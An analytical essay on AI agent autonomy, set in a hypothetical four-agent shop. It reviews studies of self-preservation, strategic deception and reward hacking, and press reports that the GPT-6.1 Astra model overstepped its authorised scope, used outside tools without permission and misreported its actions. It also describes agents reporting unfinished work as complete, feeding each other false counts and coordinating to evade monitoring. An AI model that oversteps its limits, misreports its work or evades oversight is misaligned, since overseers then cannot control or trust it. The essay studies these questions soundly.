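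The test is strict about where goals come from but much less strict about where motivations come from. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe allow motivations to be innate, and they point out that designers can build in suitable ones to control an agent from within. Whether the shop's agents pass therefore depends on how we describe their aim. "Have 20,000 euros in the account by the 31st" is a goal, and the agents adopted it from the owner. "Make a profit" specifies no particular state of affairs and resembles a motivation such as greed. If it works inside the agents as a motivation, producing new goals as circumstances change, they pass the test, even though it seemed certain to exclude them. A programmer could look up the motivations of an agent built to Luck and d'Inverno's design, but a language model contains no such list, so we are largely free to choose either description for today's agents.

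### From choosing means to replacing the aim

The shop's agents could depart from the owner's instructions to different degrees. At the smallest degree, the pricing agent only chooses how to pursue the goal it was given. It might find, for example, that umbrellas sell better with a small discount every rainy day than with one big cut. This is only executive autonomy. Michael Wheeler accepts in his chapter *Autonomy*, in the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, that such a system is autonomous in a mild sense, because people have ceded significant control to it within its domain.

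An agent that sets subgoals goes further. The advertising agent might decide that the shop needs 5,000 newsletter subscribers by autumn, although the owner never mentioned a newsletter. Castelfranchi lists goals like this one among those an agent discovers by reasoning. They are instrumental, meaning that their value comes from the end they serve. Castelfranchi would still grant the agent only executive autonomy if the end is the owner's, but Luck and d'Inverno would call the agent autonomous if profit is one of its own motivations.

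Agents can also reinterpret the goal they were given. In the third week, the four agents might discuss whether "profit" means cash this month or the health of the business over several years. They might choose the second meaning and begin giving generous refunds, which lose money now but win loyal customers. They would then be pursuing a different outcome under the same instructions.

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig would grant autonomy to an agent that reinterprets its goal, because he considers this, for all practical purposes, a case of an agent determining its own goal. *Fully Autonomous AI* (Totschnig, 2020) argues that an agent can understand a goal only through its understanding of the world, so what the goal means to it will probably shift as it learns. The main example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary superintelligent AI, whose goal is to make as many paper clips as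 possible. Following the philosopher Steve Petersen, Totschnig asks whether an object still counts as a paper clip once the AI has used up all the paper and everyone who might have clipped it. An AI that answered no would stop well short of converting the universe into paper clips. More exact wording would not remove the problem, because technical terms depend on scientific theories, which change. Someone who received an old instruction about "phlogiston", a substance that chemists no longer believe in, would have to decide what its author would have wanted.

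This seems too generous as a general rule. A new employee has to work out what the boss means by "profit", and we normally call that following instructions. It matters whether the agents treat the owner's word as final. If they would drop the refunds as soon as the owner wrote "I meant this month", they were trying to find the owner's goal. If they would read that message and carry on, Totschnig's description fits them much better.

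Finally, the agents could replace profit with a different aim, such as giving the umbrellas away to people caught in the rain. Wheeler's fuller kind of autonomy requires an agent to form its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience and evidence, so a considered change like this would be good evidence of that autonomy.

However, an agent's aim can change without deliberation or self-government. For example, a corrupted file could turn a profit-seeking agent into a charitable one. In a reply published alongside Castelfranchi's, the computer scientist Pei Wang made a related point about self-modifying systems. He argued that letting a system modify more of its parts does not necessarily make it more intelligent, because the justification for each change also matters and every system "needs an invariant core".

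| Step | Example in the shop | Who would grant autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing means | A discount on rainy days | Castelfranchi, executive autonomy only; Wheeler, in the mild sense |
| Setting subgoals | A newsletter with 5,000 subscribers | Luck and d'Inverno, if profit is the agent's own motivation |
| Reinterpreting the aim | "Profit" comes to mean long-term health | Totschnig |
| Replacing the aim | Umbrellas for people in the rain | Wheeler, in the full sense, if the agent revised its aim for reasons; ISO/IEC, if no external control remains |

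Wheeler also discusses the view of the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, which does not fit into the table. She treats autonomy as a matter of degree along three dimensions: how far an agent's own experience has shaped the mechanisms behind its behaviour, how far those mechanisms arose within the agent rather than from external design, and how far the agent can reflect on and change them. An agent would become more autonomous as it advanced along these dimensions, but no single step would make it autonomous.

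The steps measure how far an agent has moved from its instructions, which is not quite the same as whether its goals are its own. Castelfranchi's motivational autonomy requires an agent to have its own goals, but it could have had them from the start without replacing any others. The shop's agents began with the owner's aim, so the most visible sign of such autonomy would be if they considered that aim and replaced it.

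### The argument from origin

Many people would object that an agent could not have goals of its own even if it changed its aim. Developers trained the model and the owner typed in an aim, which together seem to explain everything the agent pursues. On this argument, a goal that others put into an agent remains theirs.

If a goal with an outside cause could never be an agent's own, people would have no goals of their own either. Nobody chooses the genes and upbringing that give them their earliest wants, and later choices build on those. Castelfranchi lists the goals that evolution gives an animal and the motives that an engineer designs under the same heading, "inborn/given".

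Evolution had no purposes for us, whereas the developers and the owner chose the agents' goals to suit themselves. This difference doesn't settle whether the goals are the agents' own, because parents also choose goals for their children to suit themselves. A woman whose parents steered her towards medicine from the age of four may be a doctor by conviction at forty. Before deciding whose goal it is, we would want to know how she regards it now.

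Harry Frankfurt thought that a desire is a person's own if they endorse it. His essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) compares two drug addicts who both want the drug. One hates this desire and wants to be free of it, while the other is glad to have it. Only the willing addict has made the desire his own, whatever first caused it. By this standard, for profit to be the pricing agent's own goal, the agent would have to want profit to guide it.

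Asking an agent whether it endorses its goals is not much use, because a language model can endorse or reject the goal of making a profit equally fluently, depending on how the question is worded. The answer would be more convincing if it affected what the agent did, so that the agent dropped the goals it rejected and kept to those it endorsed, even under pressure.

Alfred Mele's manipulation cases are meant to show that endorsing a value is not enough to make it one's own. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely hard because of values she developed over her life. Beth has other interests until her dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth now endorses her devotion to work as fully as Ann does, but most people feel it is not really hers. According to Mele, this is because the brainwashing bypassed Beth's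 capacity to assess her own values.

Beth is not a very good analogy for an AI system, because she had values and judgement before the brainwashers arrived. A model has neither before its initial training, so the training has nothing to bypass. Retraining is a closer parallel. If a model already had stable aims and some ability to assess them, and its developers then overwrote those aims, Mele's objection would apply to the new aims.

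A later thought experiment by Mele more closely resembles an AI agent's initial training. A goddess assembles a fertilised egg so that the man who grows from it will perform a particular act thirty years later. Philosophers disagree about whether he is less autonomous than a man who grew from an identical egg formed by chance. The argument from origin works only if he is less autonomous, and it is hard to find a reason for thinking so that would not also count against everyone else's autonomy.

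### The power to revise a goal

Totschnig takes Immanuel Kant's idea of giving oneself the law to mean deciding for oneself what to aim at or which principle to act on. On this reading, a goal that came from a developer could become the agent's own if the agent could examine it and decide, based on reasons, whether to keep or change it.

Many writers on the long-term risks of AI hold that no rational artificial agent would ever abandon its final goal, the one that all its other goals serve. Their reasoning, which Totschnig calls the finality argument, is that a rational agent judges every possible action by its final goal. Abandoning that goal would make it less likely to be achieved, so the agent would always judge the change to be a bad move. Dennis (2020) explains in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* that anyone who accepts this argument and wants an AI that is friendly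 to humanity must work out how to specify friendliness in the agent's utility function, the formula that ranks outcomes for it.

People sometimes change their ultimate goals, as when someone leaves politics to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that humans never had a final goal, because evolution left us with a muddle of competing drives. Totschnig concedes that this reply has some force and rests his case on a different argument, that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal is binding only if some value or principle supports it, so it would adopt only goals that seemed valid to it.

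Totschnig calls this argument "incontrovertible", but it has a gap. An anthropologist can understand why a sect's rules bind its members without feeling bound by them. Similarly, an AI might understand what makes a goal valid and still be motivated only to make paper clips. Totschnig would have to show that understanding a reason gives one some inclination to act on it, which philosophers have disputed for centuries. The Ethics Blog (2022) raises a different objection. Totschnig criticises others for modelling future AI on today's narrow systems, but he may himself be modelling it on how humans see themselves, as beings who critically reconsider their final goals.

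Totschnig claimed only that fully autonomous AI is possible in principle, not that anyone could build it in 2020. He thought the systems of the time kept their goals because each understood only one domain, so a self-driving car would never learn anything that could cast doubt on driving. Agents built on language models are much less confined to one domain. The shop's pricing agent can discuss Kant, but experiments would have to show whether such a discussion could change its goals.

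The argument from origin therefore fails as a claim about every goal that came from outside, but it does apply to an agent that can only carry out the goal it was given. Nothing in the description of the shop so far shows that its agents can do more than carry out the goal of making a profit.

### A different goal and a goal of one's own

Overseers worry mainly about goals that differ from theirs. An agent can have such a goal without the goal being its own, and it can also have a goal of its own that matches theirs.

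Suppose the developers of the customer agent trained it only on cases where the customer wanted a refund. It learned to give refunds, which during training looked the same as solving customers' problems. In the shop, it refunds a customer who wanted a replacement umbrella. Its goal differs from the owner's, but the agent neither chose nor examined that goal. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, and it can happen even when the developers specified the right goal.

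An agent whose goal differs from its owner's may still be pursuing someone else's goal. If the developers trained the agent never to lie to customers and the owner tells it to deny that the umbrellas are faulty, the agent may refuse. The owner has then lost some control to the developers rather than to the agent.

For the opposite case, imagine an agent that can reconsider its aims. It thinks about abandoning profit, finds that the owner's family lives on the shop's income, and decides that this income is worth working for. The goal is now the agent's own on both Frankfurt's and Kant's views, though it is still the same as the owner's. Comparing the agent's actions with its instructions would not reveal that the goal has become its own, because the two match.

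### Evidence about current models

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic recent assessment in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They define loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour, and they concentrate on systems that might resist correction and seek power. They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of them rated each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They then combined the ratings into a verdict on each property. A verdict of "weakly plausible" means that there is supporting evidence with significant flaws, and is not an estimate of probability.

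The last column below gives what a positive finding would mean for the independence of an agent's goals. The review does not address that question in this form.

| Property | Verdict | What a positive finding would show about goals |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Weakly plausible | The system pursues goals, which may be anyone's |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Weakly plausible | Its goal differs from the intended one |
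| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward used in training) | Weakly plausible | It pursues the score instead of what the designers meant |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | It resists shutdown, possibly as a subgoal of its task |
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | It misleads people for some purpose, which may be a given one |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible | Nothing directly, since this is an ability |
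| Autonomous replication (copying itself) | Speculative | Nothing directly, since this is an ability |
| Situational awareness (knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible | It has some of the self-knowledge needed to examine its goals |

Even if the review had given every property the highest rating, it would not have shown that models have goals of their own. Misgeneralisation and reward hacking are ways a model can end up with a goal other than the intended one. Self-preservation is especially easy to over-interpret, because staying switched on helps with almost any task. If the stock agent tried to avoid a shutdown so that it could finish the month's orders, it would have set itself a subgoal that serves the owner's aim.

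Situational awareness matters most to whether an agent can revise its goals, since an agent that knows nothing about itself can hardly assess them. The strongest study of situational awareness found evidence against agents having it, but the verdict depends heavily on the scoring. Stricter rules change it to "highly implausible", and more generous ones could change it to "weakly plausible".

The review gives little basis for judging the models of late 2026. Most of it concerns what systems can do rather than what they are inclined to do, and having a goal is largely a matter of inclination. None of the studies had high validity outside the laboratory. Uuk and colleagues also suspect that their selection favours striking positive results, because studies that find nothing attract less attention. But the review may also understate the properties of newer models, since the models it covers date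 from mid-2025 or earlier and Uuk and colleagues note that several of the properties are becoming more pronounced.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and acting outside scope

More recent evidence comes from GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It also showed more of what OpenAI calls deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on telling users about its work. The press reports do not give rates, so it is hard to tell how often any of this happened.

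An agent that ignores the limits on its task can look as if it has plans of its own even when it is pursuing the user's goal, as seems to have happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. The complaint in Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* is that the model could continue with a user's task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. It had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance staying in scope with pushing through obstacles. A model that tries too hard to finish the user's task belongs on the lowest step of the ladder, because it still has the user's goal and has only taken more freedom over the means than anyone gave it. Digital Trends similarly describes the agents in the Hugging Face incident as trying to complete their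 assignment.

Suppose the shop owner limits the advertising agent to two platforms, and it opens an account on a third because umbrellas sell well there. The agent has broken a rule to increase the owner's profit. It might have misread the rule, or its training might have rewarded finishing tasks more reliably than respecting limits. It might also have an independent goal, but the breach alone gives no reason to prefer that explanation.

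The inaccurate reports are more worrying, since an agent secretly pursuing another goal would have a reason to hide what it did. But an agent might also leave something out to keep the user's task from being interrupted, or because it keeps poor track of its own actions. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied reported unfinished jobs as complete, and they could have done so without a hidden goal.

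This behaviour also seems capable of improving or worsening between versions. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the earlier model in the line, was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. GPT-6.1 then fell short, and OpenAI plans to investigate the cause. This pattern is consistent with the behaviour being a by-product of training for persistence, but it does not rule out other explanations.

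To be evidence of an independent goal, the agent's unauthorised actions would have to serve a purpose that no reasonable reading of its task could explain. The agent would also have to pursue that purpose at the task's expense, and do so again when given a different task. A badly trained agent might behave this way too, so the evidence would show that the agent had a goal other than its task, but not whether it had made that goal its own. The shop owner could start by cancelling the umbrella campaign, telling the advertising agent that it is over, and checking whether the account on the third platform becomes inactive.

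## Sorting messages between agents by what they change

The shop's owner gave the agents no instructions all month, but the agents may have been directing one another. Their permission to communicate does not show whether they did. Permission is separate from influence, from use (the messages the agents actually exchange), and from dependence. An agent depends on communication if it cannot do its job properly without communicating.

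The shop's settings could be identical in all of the following months:

- The agents never write to each other.
- They exchange 300 messages a day, but the pricing agent charges exactly what it would have charged anyway.
- The pricing agent cannot see the warehouse and needs a nightly count from the stock agent. It works out for itself what to charge.
- The pricing agent can see everything it needs, but it makes every price cut that the stock agent asks for.

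Another agent runs the pricing only in the last of these months, so the permission doesn't settle whether the pricing agent is autonomous. The pricing agent that needs the nightly count depends on the stock agent but still makes the decisions. The pricing agent that obeys another agent could set prices without it but decides very little.

Each also needs different evidence. An owner can find evidence of permission in the settings and evidence of use in the message log, and could discover dependence by closing the channel for a day. Influence is the hardest to establish because the owner must compare what the agent did with what it would have done without the message.

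### The case for "cooperative rather than autonomous"

The strongest case that communication rules out autonomy comes from J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation for road vehicles, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The engineering association that publishes it, SAE International (2021, section 7.1.1), accepts that a driving system may be autonomous if it performs all its functions "independently and self-sufficiently". But it says that systems that depend on communication or cooperation with outside entities "should be considered cooperative rather than autonomous". The April 2021 edition is still current, and this wording has not changed since SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016).

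SAE International objects that loose use of "autonomous" obscures whether a vehicle depends on outsiders for important functions, such as collecting data. Suppose a car can tell whether a traffic light is red only from a radio signal. If the transmitter breaks, the car doesn't know when to stop, and the word "autonomous" will have misled anyone who bought it. The shop's pricing agent could be in the same position. If only the stock agent can see the warehouse, a fault in the stock agent could make every price wrong. An owner who thinks of the pricing agent as autonomous might not look for the fault there.

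The argument applies to the other agents too. The customer agent cannot promise a delivery date without the stock agent, and the advertising agent needs to know which products have run out. If each agent depends on the others for something important, all four are cooperative by this standard.

However, the test is whether a system depends on communication, and a system can communicate without depending on it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), the current edition of the companion standard J3216, covers vehicles that exchange messages. Its note on scope states that nothing in the document is meant to suggest that driving automation requires such cooperation to be safe. A pricing agent that reads the warehouse records itself and treats the stock agent's messages as a second opinion would be like a car that drives safely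 without exchanging messages.

The test is also hard to transfer from cars to software. A car has cameras that show it the road, but a software agent learns almost everything through connections that somebody else maintains, such as a supplier's website or a payment provider's records. If all of these count as outside entities, hardly any agent with a web browser is autonomous, even if it is the only agent in the world. That may be a fair reason to doubt that such agents are self-sufficient, but it has little to do with agents talking to one another.

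According to SAE International, robotics and AI researchers used "autonomous" for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. Casual usage later broadened the word to cover everything a system does. The earlier meaning suggests a more useful distinction, between self-sufficiency and independence in deciding. An agent that depends on others is not self-sufficient, but it can still decide independently, just as a doctor who needs laboratory results to treat a patient still chooses the treatment.

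The sentence about cooperative systems also appears in J3016's list of deprecated terms, which the standard does not use. SAE International avoids "autonomous" partly because even the most advanced driving systems obey their users' commands and so are not self-governing. The sentence is therefore advice to people who still use the word, and J3016 would not call a system autonomous even if it never communicated.

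Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a US framework for unmanned vehicles and robots, treats communication in nearly the opposite way. It includes communicating in a system's autonomy, along with abilities such as sensing, planning and acting. On this view, the pricing agent is more autonomous if it can ask the stock agent for a count, because it can pursue its goal in more situations.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because ALFUS treats the ability to communicate as part of autonomy, while SAE International asks whether a system needs to communicate. An agent that can ask for help, but carries on with slightly worse prices when nobody answers, rates well under both. Neither view explains what is wrong with the pricing agent that can work without other agents but obeys the stock agent anyway. To explain that, we have to look at what the messages change.

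### Environment, beliefs and goals

In *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, the computer scientists Barber and Martin started with the common definition of autonomy as freedom from human intervention, oversight or control. They found it too narrow for systems of many agents, where the human user may be far removed from what any particular agent does. They wanted a definition that also covers intervention by other agents, as Wooldridge and Jennings's does with the phrase "humans or others".

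No agent can be free from every kind of intervention, so Barber and Martin separated three kinds by what the other agent changes:

- *The environment.* The stock agent buys 200 more umbrellas, and the pricing agent now has a full warehouse to deal with.
- *Beliefs.* The stock agent tells the pricing agent that the warehouse is full.
- *Goals and tasks.* The stock agent gives the pricing agent the task of clearing the umbrellas by Friday.

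A single message can do more than one of these things. When the stock agent assigns the pricing agent a task, the pricing agent also comes to believe that the stock agent wants the task done. Sending the message also slightly changes the environment. Barber and Martin recommend classing each message by its primary effect, which for an assignment is the change in the receiver's goals. They admit that this can be difficult, because one change leads to others and an observer may not know how the agent works inside.

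Only assigning goals and tasks counts against an agent's autonomy under Barber and Martin's main definition. They define an agent's autonomy about a goal as the degree to which it decides how to pursue that goal without intervention from any other agent. If another agent reports that the warehouse is full, the pricing agent still has to work out what to do about it, whereas an assignment makes part of that decision for it. Barber and Martin point out that an agent with authority can assign a task without convincing the other agent that it is worth doing. They also argue that oversight or control can have a practical effect only through such intervention, so their definition doesn't need to mention either separately.

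That last step is doubtful. The shop's owner could control the advertising agent by putting only 50 euros in its account, which changes its environment without assigning it anything. An agent can also control another by changing its beliefs. Suppose the warehouse holds 40 umbrellas, but the stock agent reports 4,000 to get the price lowered. The pricing agent does its own arithmetic and cuts the price, so the stock agent has chosen the result without intervening in how the pricing agent reasons.

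Under Barber and Martin's definition, the deceived agent would keep its autonomy. This seems reasonable if the agent could easily have checked the number, but much less so if it had no other source. Under Nowostawski and Purvis's data test, no single agent can be absolutely autonomous in a closed system, because all the data there depend in some way on what the agents do. A false count should therefore weigh most heavily against the pricing agent's autonomy when the stock agent is its only source. If the pricing agent has other sources, its autonomy depends on whether it would use them to resist a false report, and finding that out requires testing its behaviour.

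Like Castelfranchi, Barber and Martin judge autonomy separately for each goal. They attribute disagreement about whether a thermostat is autonomous to people having different goals in mind. The thermostat keeps the room within a temperature range by itself, but it does not choose the temperature. Once everyone accepts both points, they only have to decide how much each goal matters to the overall judgement.

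Suppose the pricing agent sets everyday prices without interference but takes orders from the stock agent whenever the shop has to clear umbrellas. This exception hardly affects an overall judgement of the pricing agent's autonomy if umbrellas make up 2 percent of sales, but it affects most of the agent's job if the shop sells mostly umbrellas. Counting messages would not reveal this difference, since one clearance order could matter more than a thousand exchanges about other products.

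### Four classes of cooperation on the road

J3216 sorts messages differently. It was written for vehicles and roadside equipment, whose messages may affect how a vehicle drives. Its four classes run from A to D in order of increasing cooperation, according to FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated mobility that takes its definitions from the 2021 edition of J3216.

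In Class A, status-sharing, the sender reports where it is and what it perceives. FAME's *Status-sharing cooperation* (2025) gives the example of a device at a crosswalk that alerts nearby vehicles to an approaching pedestrian. In Class B, intent-sharing, the sender announces what it plans to do. A car might announce a lane change, and the car behind might slow down to make room. FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2024) notes that the receivers need not act on the announcement, and that every vehicle must drive competently whatever the others do.

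In class C, agreement-seeking, vehicles exchange messages to settle on a plan. One vehicle can propose what another should do, and the other can accept or reject it. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) requires participants to have both the ability and the authority to agree, so a vehicle that could only accept would not really be taking part.

Class D is prescriptive cooperation, summed up as "I will do as directed." A transport authority or a company's control centre tells particular vehicles what to do, and they comply whether or not they are willing. FAME's *Prescriptive cooperation* (2025) explains that this class relies on an existing understanding that receivers will follow commands under particular circumstances.

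Under this requirement, the text of a message does not determine its class. Suppose the shop's stock agent writes to the pricing agent that the umbrella price must fall by 30 percent. If the two have a standing arrangement that the pricing agent carries out clearance orders, the message is prescriptive. Without that arrangement, it is a bluntly worded proposal that the pricing agent may turn down. To find out which it is, the owner would have to look for the arrangement in the agents' instructions and earlier messages.

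The sender's behaviour can also suggest whether it treats the receiver as autonomous. Nowostawski and Purvis describe an external view of autonomy, which they associate with Weigand and Dignum, in which an agent has to assume that the agents it deals with are autonomous and prepare for the consequences. A stock agent treats the pricing agent as free to refuse if it waits for an answer and has a plan in case the answer is no. If it books new goods into the space before the pricing agent has replied, it seems to take obedience for granted.

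### Eight messages from the shop

The table sorts eight messages by both schemes. J3216 was not designed for shops, so its classes apply here only by analogy.

| Message | What it mainly changes (Barber and Martin) | Nearest J3216 class |
|---|---|---|
| The stock agent reports correctly that there are 400 umbrellas | Beliefs | A, status-sharing |
| The advertising agent announces an umbrella campaign for Friday | Beliefs | B, intent-sharing |
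| The stock agent offers to delay a delivery if the pricing agent cuts the price by 10 percent | Goals, but only weakly | C, agreement-seeking |
| The stock agent orders a 30 percent cut under a standing arrangement that the pricing agent obeys | Goals | D, prescriptive |
| The pricing agent approves the stock agent's plan to buy 500 umbrellas, which could not go ahead otherwise | Goals | C in form, though the approver has a veto |
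| The stock agent reports 4,000 umbrellas, although its own records show 40 | Beliefs | A, status-sharing |
| The advertising agent sends the shop's software a new maximum discount, which the pricing agent cannot exceed | Environment | None |
| The customer agent tells the others to aim for satisfied customers instead of profit from now on | Goals | None |

The schemes agree about honest reports and announcements. J3216 separates messages about the current situation from messages about what an agent plans to do, but this makes little difference to whether the receiver decides for itself.

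They first differ over the offer and the order. Barber and Martin treat both as interventions in the pricing agent's decisions, of different strengths, whereas J3216 puts them in separate classes according to whether the receiver may refuse. J3216's distinction is more useful for judging autonomy, because the pricing agent can accept an offer and still have made the decision, much as a shopkeeper decides when accepting a supplier's terms.

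Barber and Martin's scheme works better than J3216 for the approval. The stock agent can't buy anything without the pricing agent's consent, and the approval is part of how it decides what to buy. J3216 classes accepting a plan as agreement-seeking, so the message could pass for an exchange between equals.

The new maximum discount shows a weakness in both approaches. For Barber and Martin, it changes only the environment, which they do not count against autonomy. J3216 has no class for it, because nobody is asking the pricing agent to cooperate. Yet the limit restricts the agent more than an order to keep discounts below 10 percent would, because the agent could disobey an order but has no way around a limit enforced by software.

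The customer agent's message would change the shop's purpose more than any of the other messages would. Prescriptive cooperation covers specific actions in the near future, so it doesn't include a permanent change of aim. The message fits most naturally in Barber and Martin's category of goals, although they describe this kind of intervention mainly as choosing the subtasks that serve a higher-level goal. If the other agents simply adopted the new aim, they would be replacing the owner's goal with the customer agent's goal rather than one of their own.

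The false report is the most troubling case, because both schemes group it with an honest count. Neither scheme covers whether a report is true or whether the receiver can check it, so anyone who sorts a real message log needs to consider both.

Messages between language-model agents are also harder to sort than the table suggests, because one sentence can do several things. In its original umbrella message, the stock agent reports that the warehouse is full and may also be ordering a price cut. A person sorting the log should separate the report from the order, because the pricing agent might check the report but ignore the order, or obey the order without reading the report.

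### When the overseer is another agent

Human oversight and an agent's room to decide can change separately. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes autonomy as the degree to which an agent can decide on and execute actions independently. The software around the model can limit this autonomy with approval checkpoints. If a shop's owner used to approve every purchase the stock agent made and now hands this job to the pricing agent, the shop becomes more autonomous in relation to its owner, who no longer sees the purchases. But the stock agent is no freer to buy than before, provided the pricing agent is just as strict.

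Where the overseer got its authority also matters. If the owner appointed the pricing agent to check purchases, it exercises authority on the owner's behalf and, on Ferreira's account, the owner could overrule it at any time.

Agents can also arrange such relationships among themselves. Barber and Martin describe agents that reorganise while they run, changing who makes decisions about a goal and who must carry them out. With free messaging, the shop's agents could agree in the second week that the stock agent will run all promotions. The pricing agent would have agreed freely, but would then be taking orders about promotions. The communication settings would not have changed, and an owner who never read the messages wouldn't know.

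The directing agent might even belong to someone else. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share a set of rules, and open environments with no central authority. The shop's four agents are of the first kind, so the owner controls them all. If a supplier's agent began to dictate how many umbrellas the stock agent buys, the owner could switch off the stock agent but not the supplier's agent.

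Oversight by an agent can be useful. The pricing agent might catch an order for 5,000 umbrellas that should have been for 500, and it can check purchases at three in the morning. But it could share the stock agent's blind spots, particularly if both use the same model. The failures Reid and colleagues discuss include agents coordinating in hidden ways to evade monitoring, and communication between agents becoming too obscure for people to follow. An overseeing agent might be part of either problem.

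Agents can also oversee each other. If the pricing agent approves purchases and the stock agent approves prices, both are overseen, but no person sees what either does. The owner could truthfully tell an insurer that a second party approves every purchase and every price. The insurer should ask whether that party is a person or an agent and, if an agent, who checks it.

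## Testing whether an agent still decides for itself

A message log cannot show whether the pricing agent weighed the stock agent's request for a price cut or simply obeyed it. That depends on what the pricing agent would have done if the request had been worse, or if the warehouse had been half empty.

### Castelfranchi's double filter

Castelfranchi proposed in 1995 that an agent needs a "double filter" against influence, which gives it control over both its beliefs and its goals. Suppose the stock agent writes that the warehouse is full and asks for a 30 percent cut. In a pricing agent with both filters, the message would go through these steps:

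1. *Relevance.* The agent asks whether the claim bears on anything it is doing. The amount of stock affects the best price, so this claim passes.
2. *Credibility.* The agent asks whether the claim is likely to be true. If the stock agent reported 400 umbrellas yesterday and no delivery has arrived, a report of 4,000 should fail.
3. *Usefulness to an existing goal.* The agent now believes that the warehouse is full, but it adopts the goal of cutting the price only if this serves a goal it already has, such as profit. Castelfranchi calls this self-interested goal adoption.

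He adds "introspective competence" to the guarantees for beliefs. This presumably means that an agent is the best authority on its own mind. If the stock agent writes "you already agreed to this", the pricing agent can check its own records instead of trusting the sender.

With the second filter in place, others can change the agent's goals only by giving it beliefs that make a new goal look useful. A dishonest sender, such as a stock agent that inflates its count, can get around the filter this way. *Bounded autonomy*, a summary of work by Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi, points out that agents acquire goals from beliefs about their interests and that these beliefs can be false. The second filter therefore protects an agent only as well as the first. In his later commentary, Castelfranchi asks for "autonomy in believing", which includes having independent sources of information and grounding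 beliefs in arguments and evidence.

A language model has no separate component for either filter. The same model reads both the owner's instructions and the other agents' messages as text. It might still behave as if it had filters, and *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) provides some evidence about the first one. Hu and Qu tested six open-weight models. Each model answered a question, read six lines asserting a wrong answer, and answered again. The models abandoned 66.5 percent of their correct answers when the lines named no speaker, and 79.4 percent when the lines were attributed to a panel of expert professors. They abandoned only 10.3 percent when the researchers just asked them to double-check.

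A working credibility filter should have stopped most of the anonymous assertions. The models did take some account of relevance, though. In a smaller test on two of them, labelling the lines as an unrelated random string reduced the share of abandoned answers from 97 to 52 percent. The models were small, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and larger ones may filter better. But in the one family that Hu and Qu tested at three sizes, the larger models were more susceptible.

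### Promises and threats

Castelfranchi also claims that nobody can change another agent's beliefs with promises or threats. He calls this the "Pascal law", after the philosopher who argued that people would benefit from believing in God but saw that they cannot start believing for that reason alone. Suppose the stock agent promises the pricing agent a favour for believing that the warehouse is full. The pricing agent may say that the warehouse is full, but the promise gives it no new reason to think so.

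Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment on language models, reported in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*. They told each of six models that it was in a meeting of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple. The model privately preferred one fruit, and the participants it had consulted all wanted the other. Four of the six models sided with these participants more often when the ballot was named than when it was secret. Five did so more often when the prompt said the vote would count in their performance review than when it said it would not. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the named ballot but conformed much more when the vote would count in its review.

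This shows that social incentives can change a model's vote, which is compatible with Castelfranchi's law. A person can vote for the banana to please her boss while still preferring the apple, and neither fruit was a correct answer that anyone could believe in. Bito and colleagues also examined the internal state of one model. In its earlier layers, making the ballot public shifted that state in a different direction from telling the model that its peers had seen the room. This preliminary result fits the idea that pressure and information work differently.

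Still, the law may hold less reliably for language-model agents than for people, because many agents remember earlier work only through their notes and messages. Suppose the pricing agent writes "the warehouse is full" under threat of a bad review, then reads its log the next morning. Nothing in the log marks the sentence as insincere, so the threat may have produced a belief after all. An experimenter could check this by restarting a threatened agent from its log and seeing what price it sets.

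### Accounts of human autonomy

Philosophers have asked similar questions about people, whose views are also influenced by others. Gerald Dworkin's *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988) requires procedural independence. A person must be able to reflect on her desires and accept or change them, and others must not have shaped that reflection by means that undermine it, such as hypnosis or manipulation. A patient who decides to do whatever her doctor recommends can still be autonomous. By this standard, the pricing agent could choose to follow the stock agent on clearance sales and still decide for itself, provided the stock agent did not use false counts to persuade it.

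In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman judges whether a desire is autonomous by how it developed. Roughly, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her reflection must also be minimally rational and free from influences that inhibit it. A desire's history matters when agents message constantly, because an agent could gradually become obedient over 3,000 messages, none of which looked like a decision to obey. To test for this, the owner could show the pricing agent the whole exchange and see whether it stops obeying.

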